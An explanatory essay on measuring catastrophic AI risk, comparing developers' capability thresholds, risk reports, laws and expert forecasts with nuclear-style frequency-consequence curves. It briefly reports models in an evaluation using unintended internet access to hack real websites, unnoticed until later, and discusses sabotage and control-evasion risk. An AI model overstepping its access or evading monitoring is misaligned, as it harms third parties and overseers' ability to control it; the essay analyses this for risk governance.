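Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for handling dangerous ones, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the subject. People describe the risk of an AI catastrophe in several forms, which differ in what they state about likelihood and severity:

| Form | Likelihood | Severity |
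|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (how much calculation went into training a model) | None | None |
| Capability threshold (what a model can do) | None | None |
| Company's risk rating | A word, such as "low" | A word, such as "catastrophic" |
| Legal definition of catastrophe | None | One minimum |
| "Probability of doom" | One number, often with no period | One outcome, often vague |
| Risk threshold | One or more numbers | One or more numbers |

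An analyst could draw a criterion line only from the last of these, and only if it had several pairs of numbers. Developers rely mainly on capability thresholds and risk ratings.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer should add safety measures or hold a model back. Anthropic first published a policy based on such thresholds in 2023. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon. Another threshold covers models with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that rely on them.

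The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the most exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic explains that if the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the speed means it grows 81-fold. The threshold doesn't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe would be once a model crosses it, or of how many people it might kill.

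OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds too. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but gives no frequency for it.

A company needs a test to apply a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other group had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at Deloitte, a consulting firm, gave the control group an average of 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 an average of 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every participant made critical mistakes. The result was below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set, but the company gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for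 them.

To put this result on an F-N diagram, an analyst would also need to know how many groups attempt such an attack each year, how often they succeed without AI, and how many people a successful attack kills. Suppose ten groups a year try, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, and Claude multiplies that chance by 2.53, the same factor by which it raised marks in the trial. Successful attacks would rise from 10⁻⁴ to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. With a thousand groups, they would rise from 10⁻² to about 2.5 × 10⁻² a year, but the trial result would be the same. Anthropic acknowledges that such results are hard to translate into real danger. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

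### The case for risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made an early case for limiting risk directly. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might forbid a release that raises the chance of a given amount of damage from cyberattacks by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper plots such limits on an F-N diagram if the likelihoods and harms are numbers, and on a risk matrix if they are bands or words. It notes that regulators who limit deaths usually set several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of one.

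They did not want companies to decide by such a line yet. They advised companies to choose a risk threshold first, then trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses for most of its decisions. NRC staff did something similar when they checked that a limit on large early releases was low enough to meet the health objective for prompt death.

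Koessler and her colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. A company can measure the risk from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, whereas two capability thresholds may permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable once it has a finished model. In 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and not how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict.

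The main reason for preferring capabilities is that companies can test them. Risk is harder to estimate, because there have been few AI accidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand why models fail. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them, so neither has all the information for an estimate. As with Farmer's line, a company could also produce a conveniently low estimate that outsiders would find hard to disprove.

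These are good reasons to distrust a risk estimate, and a capability test is more reliable because capability is easier to measure. But a capability threshold doesn't remove the uncertainty. Someone still has to decide that 2.8 times the control group's score is dangerous and 2.5 times is not, and that decision depends on the same unknown attackers.

Society would also have to agree on a limit, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year. They also show that a limit depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast). The regulator replaced these with a combined limit of 10⁻⁴, which is about their sum. AI developers also set a separate threshold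 for each danger, but these thresholds can't be added together because they aren't numerical.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that emerging safety practices for the most capable models often conflict with established risk management, or may even undermine it. It also reported that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, though any F-N curve built from a risk model starts with such a list.

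### Risk reports and safety cases

Since 2025 Anthropic has gone beyond thresholds and published overall judgements of risk. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting on its own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a summary of a talk, calls it the first safety case of its kind from a leading developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. This one took six months, drew on hundreds of people and examined nine paths to disaster. A nuclear analyst would have given each path a frequency and a range of consequences, which would be enough to plot it on a frequency-consequence diagram.

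The February 2026 report covers four dangers, and has a heading for likelihood and another for magnitude in its account of a danger. The ratings themselves are in words:

| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

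Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", which overstates how much they quantify. According to the February report, the company sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage when choosing which dangers to study. Publishing those estimates would give readers single risk numbers, though not a curve.

Anthropic does give one number when it discusses sabotage. It prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more relative to its previous level. If that likelihood was 1 in 1,000, a 50% increase adds 1 in 2,000, but if it was 1 in 10, the same increase adds 1 in 20. Koessler and colleagues had warned against proportional figures for this reason. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

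Outsiders have trouble checking a rating in words. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research with access to unpublished material. It found that the evidence did not adequately support the "very low" rating and criticised the argument's rigour. Anthropic's most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, just above the 0.6 threshold at which the company could no longer rule out that the model matched a junior researcher. As counter-evidence, Anthropic cited a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months.

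In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Misalignment risk is roughly the danger that a model acts on aims its developers would object to. A reader can't tell from these labels whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

The August report does contain a formula. As the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, it defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It then divides misalignment into the kinds already known, unknown kinds that affect a model's behaviour widely, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular situations. For each kind,

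risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards miss

The sum of the three results is an expected value, so it has the same drawback as expected deaths per year. Anthropic also fills in the terms with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which can't be multiplied. If each of the three words covers a tenfold range, their product covers a thousandfold range.

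The formula is still useful because it helps locate disagreements. thezvi accepts it as true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure its parts and disputes the claim that Anthropic would notice dangerous behaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. This late discovery is direct evidence about the formula's last term and suggests a higher risk. Anthropic reasoned that its claims implied a "very low" risk, but settled on "low" to allow for uncertainty.

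### Marginal risk

Many of these judgements concern marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Koessler and colleagues recommend this measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, since a developer should not be held responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. Choosing the baseline is difficult. It could be a world without AI or one that already contains every competitor's models. They warn that if companies also include in the baseline the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

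Suppose an attack happens once in 100 years without AI, and twice in 100 years if at least one company offers a model that can help. Ten companies then release such a model. If any one of them withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so the frequency would stay at 2 × 10⁻² a year. Each company can truthfully put its own marginal risk at zero, though together they have doubled the frequency. Companies that split a chemical works between them could each meet a per-site limit in much the same way.

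In its February report, Anthropic rates both the risk its models add to that from other developers and the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. Its policy imposes further duties if the industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and the trust that oversees it must both approve the risk report.

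These rules replaced a stricter commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic made the change in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. The argument is a strong one, but under it nobody is responsible for the total risk from all developers, which an F-N curve for AI would show.

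### What counts as a catastrophe

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined catastrophe by example, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that nobody had justified these figures. The policy could just as easily have set the threshold at 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, and a company could argue for a higher one to keep its model in a lower risk class. Kasirzadeh also pointed out that several models might together cause a disaster that none would cause alone, and that the word "directly" leaves out harms such as an arms race.

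Anthropic has since dropped the figures. It now uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It deals with legal definitions in separate documents. This avoids an arbitrary number, but makes it harder for an outsider to decide whether a given disaster would count as catastrophic.

California and New York have passed laws that set numerical thresholds for harm. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion, and the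 governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

The 2001 criterion from Britain's HSE also begins at 50 deaths, but it adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills a billion both qualify. The definition is reasonable for telling developers which risks their published safety plans must address, but it would be a poor guide to how much they should spend on each.

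The European Union comes closest to asking for a curve. Its AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a possible "systemic risk". Companies that sign the act's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may give the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. A company could therefore submit a full curve, but a matrix entry of "unlikely" and "high impact" would also satisfy the code. Companies that sign also agree to define their risk tiers by capability, and may add risk estimates to those definitions.

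### The probability of doom

In public debate, people often reduce the risk from AI to a single "probability of doom". Doom usually means human extinction, which would be a point at about eight billion deaths on an F-N diagram. Some people also include a permanent loss of human control over the future, which can't be plotted on an axis of deaths because it might kill nobody.

An analyst can't plot the point without knowing the period, because the point's height depends on it. A 10% chance over the next ten years corresponds to a steady rate of about 1% a year, and a 10% chance over a century corresponds to about 0.1% a year.

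Even when a probability of doom covers a stated time period, it fixes only the far right-hand end of the curve. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction means at least a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people or more, but the chance of such a disaster could be much higher. One person might expect AI to kill either everyone or almost nobody, which gives a flat line like plant B's. Another could give the same probability of doom but expect a disaster with at least a million deaths every ten years, a hundred times as often as the flat line implies.

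## Could a curve describe catastrophic AI risk better than one probability?

Forecasts for AI disasters of different sizes can be plotted as points on a curve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people, including AI experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar reports their median estimates for two AI disasters by 2100. The first kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the second leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, which the tournament counted as extinction.

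| Group | More than 10% of humanity | Extinction | Slope between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% | −0.75 |
| AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% | −0.6 |
| Superforecasters best at predicting other people's forecasts (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% | −1.3 |
| AI experts best at predicting other people's forecasts (5) | 3% | 0.24% | −1.1 |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the two disasters are one tenfold step apart. For the superforecasters, the slope is

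log₁₀(0.38 / 2.13) ≈ −0.75

If the curve's slope is shallower than −1, the largest disasters contribute most of the expected deaths. The superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction, multiplied by 8 billion people, gives about 30 million expected deaths by 2100 from extinction alone. The experts' probability gives 240 million.

The last two rows of the table show that this conclusion depends on which forecasters one trusts. The institute rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize. The people who predicted those answers best gave slopes steeper than −1, so extinction no longer dominates in their forecasts. But five experts is a very small sample, and skill at predicting colleagues' opinions may have little to do with accuracy over 80 years.

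The lines also can't continue far to the left at the same slope. If they did, an AI disaster by 2100 would be certain, with about 5 million deaths on the superforecasters' line and 24 million on the experts' line. None of them forecast that. The real curve must flatten somewhere below 800 million deaths, but the tournament's two questions aren't enough to determine where.

### Forecasts from 2026

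The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey also covered a much smaller disaster, but the slopes above can't be updated because the published summary has no figure for extinction. It covered the largest disaster under two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

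| AI disaster by the end of 2050 | Median expert's probability | Implied average yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% | 4 × 10⁻² |
| More than 10% of humanity dead, if progress is rapid | 5% | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| More than 10% of humanity dead, if progress is slow | 1% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the first row counted only disasters with 50 or more deaths, the frequency in the rapid scenario would fall only about twentyfold while the number of deaths rose 16 million-fold. The average slope would be about −0.2, far flatter than any regulator's line. But the row would also count a software failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so the frequency of AI accidents with 50 or more deaths could be well below 4 × 10⁻² a year. The 62% also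 covers every pace of progress, whereas the other two figures assume a particular one.

Even if those problems were fixed, the middle of the curve would be missing. In the rapid scenario, a disaster with a million deaths could have a frequency anywhere between 2 × 10⁻³ and 4 × 10⁻² a year. The lack of an estimate there is odd, because governments have more experience preparing for disasters of that size than for the end of humanity.

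In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closer to filling the gap. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and those with relevant expertise divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm for the years 2025 to 2030. Adding up the probabilities from the worst level down, as with the accidents at the imaginary dam, gives a cumulative curve for each risk. For "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average probability of the worst level was 21.5%, or 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

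These curves also lack a proper horizontal axis. On MIT FutureTech's published scale, harm is catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people, costs at least $100 billion or locks in authoritarian rule worldwide. Treating the first two thresholds as equal implies a value of $100,000 per life. Switzerland's national risk analysis uses 7.4 million francs (about $9 million) per life, which would make $100 billion equivalent to roughly 11,000 deaths. The MIT FutureTech scale also has no level for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

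MIT FutureTech's own chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, discards most of the information in the curves. It plots each risk as one circle, using its average severity on a scale of 1 to 5 and the chance of harm at level 3 or above. Suppose one risk has a 50% chance of level 2 and a 50% chance of level 4. Another has a 50% chance of level 2, a 25% chance of level 3 and a 25% chance of level 5. Both average 3 and have a 50% chance of reaching level 3 or above, so their circles coincide even though only the second can cause a catastrophe (level 5).

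### The British and Dutch lines at 800 million deaths

Once there are points on a diagram, it is tempting to compare them with an existing criterion line. At 800 million deaths, the British line of 2001 gives

0.01 / (8 × 10⁸) ≈ 10⁻¹¹ a year

and the Dutch line gives

10⁻³ / (8 × 10⁸)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻²¹ a year

The superforecasters' 2.13% by 2100 is an average of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, some 20 million times the British limit.

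Failing this test is less damning than it sounds, because natural hazards fail it too. The superforecasters gave a 0.05% chance by 2100 that a catastrophe with no human cause would kill more than 10% of humanity, which is about half a million times the British limit. No estimate could demonstrate compliance with that limit, because bringing the statistical upper bound down to 10⁻¹¹ would take 240 billion years without a disaster.

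HSE anchored its line at 50 deaths for a single industrial site and warned against using it even for dams. The Dutch line did not fit an airport. Neither line was designed to limit how often a technology used worldwide may kill a tenth of humanity. Extended to that many deaths, the frequencies they allow differ by a factor of eight billion because the lines have different heights and slopes. None of this makes a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year acceptable. A limit for such disasters would need its own justification, probably starting with the total risk from all developers and what people get in return.

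### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a disaster without explaining how it would happen. Quantitative risk models break the disaster into steps, as fault trees and event trees do for reactor accidents. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a general procedure. Assessors sample the possible hazards, trace chains of events forwards from causes and backwards from harms, and record their reasoning in a workbook. If they gave each chain a frequency and a death toll, they could show the chains on an f-N plot. To add the frequencies into a cumulative F-N curve, they would also have to make sure that no two chains described the same event.

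The most detailed numbers so far concern cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The project was led by SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies without AI, the central estimates give

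10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The inputs are very uncertain. Plausible values ranged from 1 to 40 for the number of groups and from 75 to 500 for attempts per group, so there could in principle be anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

To estimate AI's effect, the team used two sets of hacking problems on which developers test their models. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated each quantity for criminals with access to an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. They discussed their answers and then revised them. The team repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution for the yearly damage.

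The experts did this for only one of the nine models, since each had to give about 50 estimates with reasons. For the rest, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different specialists. On the model that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated specialists did, in places more than ten times larger. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the level without AI, apparently having overlooked that level.

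Expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine models. It fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware attacks on large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers. The simulated specialists predicted some friction, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

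Murray and colleagues' curves show how uncertain the average yearly damage is, not how often an attack of a given size occurs, so they can't serve as F-N curves. The ransomware estimate implies 128 successful attacks a year at an average of $0.8 million, which is one point on an f-N plot. If one successful attack in 10,000 also spread out of control and cost $8 billion, the expected damage would double. Such an attack would happen only about once in 78 years, and an expert asked for typical damage could easily leave it out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and that decision makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss. Estimating how damage varies from one attack to the next would be the most useful addition to their models.

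### Changing systems and people who adapt

Engineers can give a pump a yearly failure rate because it will be much the same pump next year. The superforecasters' answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply no such steadiness for AI:

| Period | More than 10% of humanity, average per year | Extinction, average per year | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | −2 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.4 |
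| 2051 to 2100 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.6 |

The frequency of the smaller disaster rises about thirtyfold after 2030, and the shape of the curve changes. These comparisons are rough because they use differences between medians. A single curve marked "per year" would misrepresent all three periods. The vertical axis can instead show the probability over a stated period, with a separate curve for each period and each assumption about progress. In the 2026 survey, assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplied the experts' probability by about 12 for 2030 and by five for 2050 and 2100.

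AI systems also change within months, so a risk assessment for one needs a version number and an expiry date, whereas a reactor's can stay useful for years. Tying estimates to test scores, as in the cybercrime models, makes updating easier until an AI system solves every problem in the test. The analyst then needs harder problems and new expert estimates.

Frequencies are also harder to estimate when attackers adapt. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, split evenly between two methods that each succeed once in 1,000 tries. On average, they succeed once in ten years. If the developer blocks one method, a model with fixed frequencies predicts one success in twenty years, but criminals who switch to the other method still succeed once in ten. Fixed frequencies suit valves better, because repairing one valve doesn't make the next one fail more often. The analyst can model the switching,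 or draw one curve for attackers who adapt and another for those who don't. Defenders adapt too, but Murray and colleagues left out the defenders' response because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster.

The frequency of new kinds of attack is even harder to estimate. If amateurs never attack the control systems of uranium plants today, the starting frequency is zero, and multiplying it by any improvement from AI still gives zero. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that many AI risks have no precedent. It defends expert judgement as the only place to start and notes that the NRC uses it for reactors. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because reactor experts can draw on records of failed pumps and valves even where they have no record of the accident itself.

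### One fault in every copy

Copies of an AI model share their faults. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system to set drug doses, and each system has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an error that kills one patient. If the hospitals use unrelated systems, about one patient dies each year. If they all use the same model and the error comes from a bad update that affects every hospital at once, 1,000 patients die about once every 1,000 years. The expected number of deaths is one per year in both cases.

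Shared faults are one of the better reasons to draw a curve for AI risk, because systems that share faults and systems that fail independently look as different on an F-N diagram as plants A and B. Shared faults also make the risk harder to calculate, as they did for WASH-1400's control rods, and are often raised as an objection to calculating it.

Shared causes also affect how curves combine. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

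1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

or more. The researchers warn against this reading, because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated and they did not ask for a joint probability. The categories overlap as well, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

### Where the axis ends

An axis of deaths stops at about eight billion. On a logarithmic scale, the deaths of half of humanity and all of humanity are only as far apart as five deaths and ten. Anyone who thinks extinction is much more than twice as bad as killing half of humanity, because it also rules out all future generations, will find this spacing misleading. The simplest remedy is to print the probability of extinction beside the curve.

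The diagram counts deaths, so it would leave out a permanent dictatorship supported by AI surveillance, or a lasting loss of human control, if nobody was killed. The 2026 survey included a separate estimate for one harm of this kind. The median expert saw roughly a 25% chance that two more of today's largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. This estimate can be shown beside a curve of deaths without converting the loss of democracy into a number of lives.

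Gradual harm also fits an F-N curve badly, because the curve counts separate events. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes a member of the expert panel who objected that "substantial" harm, which starts at $1 million, had already happened. If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI, the loss would be $10 million, but there would be no separate event to count. Economists' ordinary measures of lost income would describe this harm better.

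### How far the experts disagree

A smooth curve through such estimates would make them look far more certain than they are. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. More discussion may not narrow the gap much. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that participants' opinions in the 2022 tournament barely converged after months of debate, and that they disagreed most about AI.

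Panels of experts also disagree with one another. The experts in the 2026 survey put the chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage at 62% by 2050 and about 16% by 2031. The panel assembled by Saeri and colleagues gave a higher chance, 21.5% by 2030, to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was the same for damage and far higher for deaths, at 1 million. Saeri and colleagues also counted political and social harms, which may explain part of the gap. They describe their figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

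A single probability of doom has the same weakness, so it is no better than a curve in this respect. The weakness is a reason to plot each group's points separately, and not to connect them where nobody has asked about catastrophes of the sizes in between.

### Who sets the limit

A criterion line for AI would need to be based on a socially accepted risk tolerance. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that none exists. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They say developers and AI safety groups have set their own limits instead, and have used the supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards for military AI.

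Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, thought that in a democracy technical experts should only quantify a risk, and other people should decide how much of it to tolerate. A curve fits that division of labour well. The developer, or preferably somebody independent, estimates the curve, and a legislature or regulator draws the line between tolerable and intolerable risk.

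Khlaaf and Myers West credit American safety limits to broad democratic deliberation, but five appointed commissioners set the American safety goals of 1986. For its criterion line, Britain's HSE inferred what society would tolerate from ministers' decisions about Canvey Island, whose residents had objected. These officials still answered to elected governments and published their reasons. A company that sets the limit for its own product is less independent than they were.

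Their other objection is harder to answer. Safety engineers assess a system for a particular use, and Khlaaf and Myers West think a general assessment of a model that can do almost anything is meaningless. If they are right, nobody can draw one trustworthy curve for such a model, though an analyst would have more success with a curve for one deployment.

### A minister's decision

Suppose a minister must decide whether a company may use an AI model to run the national electricity grid for five years. A forecast that AI has a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 would help little, because it covers every AI system in the world and doesn't show how much approving this use would change that chance.

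Analysts therefore compare three options: keeping the present system, putting the same model in charge of the whole grid, and using unrelated models in separate regions. For simplicity, assume that at most one fatal accident happens in the five years and that it kills exactly 10, 1,000 or 100,000 people.

| Chance over five years of an accident that kills | Present system | One model for the whole grid | Unrelated models by region |
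|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 or more | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 or more | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Expected deaths | 22 | 32 | 16 |

The full columns show that the regional models are at least as safe as the present system at every accident size, while a single model for the whole grid prevents ordinary accidents but raises the chance of the worst one. If the minister saw only the probability of a catastrophe with 100,000 deaths, the regional models would seem to offer no advantage over the present system. The single model would look best if the minister saw only the probability of any fatal accident.

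Expected deaths also favour the regional option, but the total doesn't show how much it depends on the row with the least evidence, the largest accident. The 0.03% chance of that accident accounts for 30 of the single model's 32 expected deaths. If the true chance were 0.003%, the total would fall to about five and the single model would be the best of the three. No trial could tell those two probabilities apart before the minister has to decide, but engineers can find out whether one bad update could black out every region at once and whether staff could still run the grid by hand.
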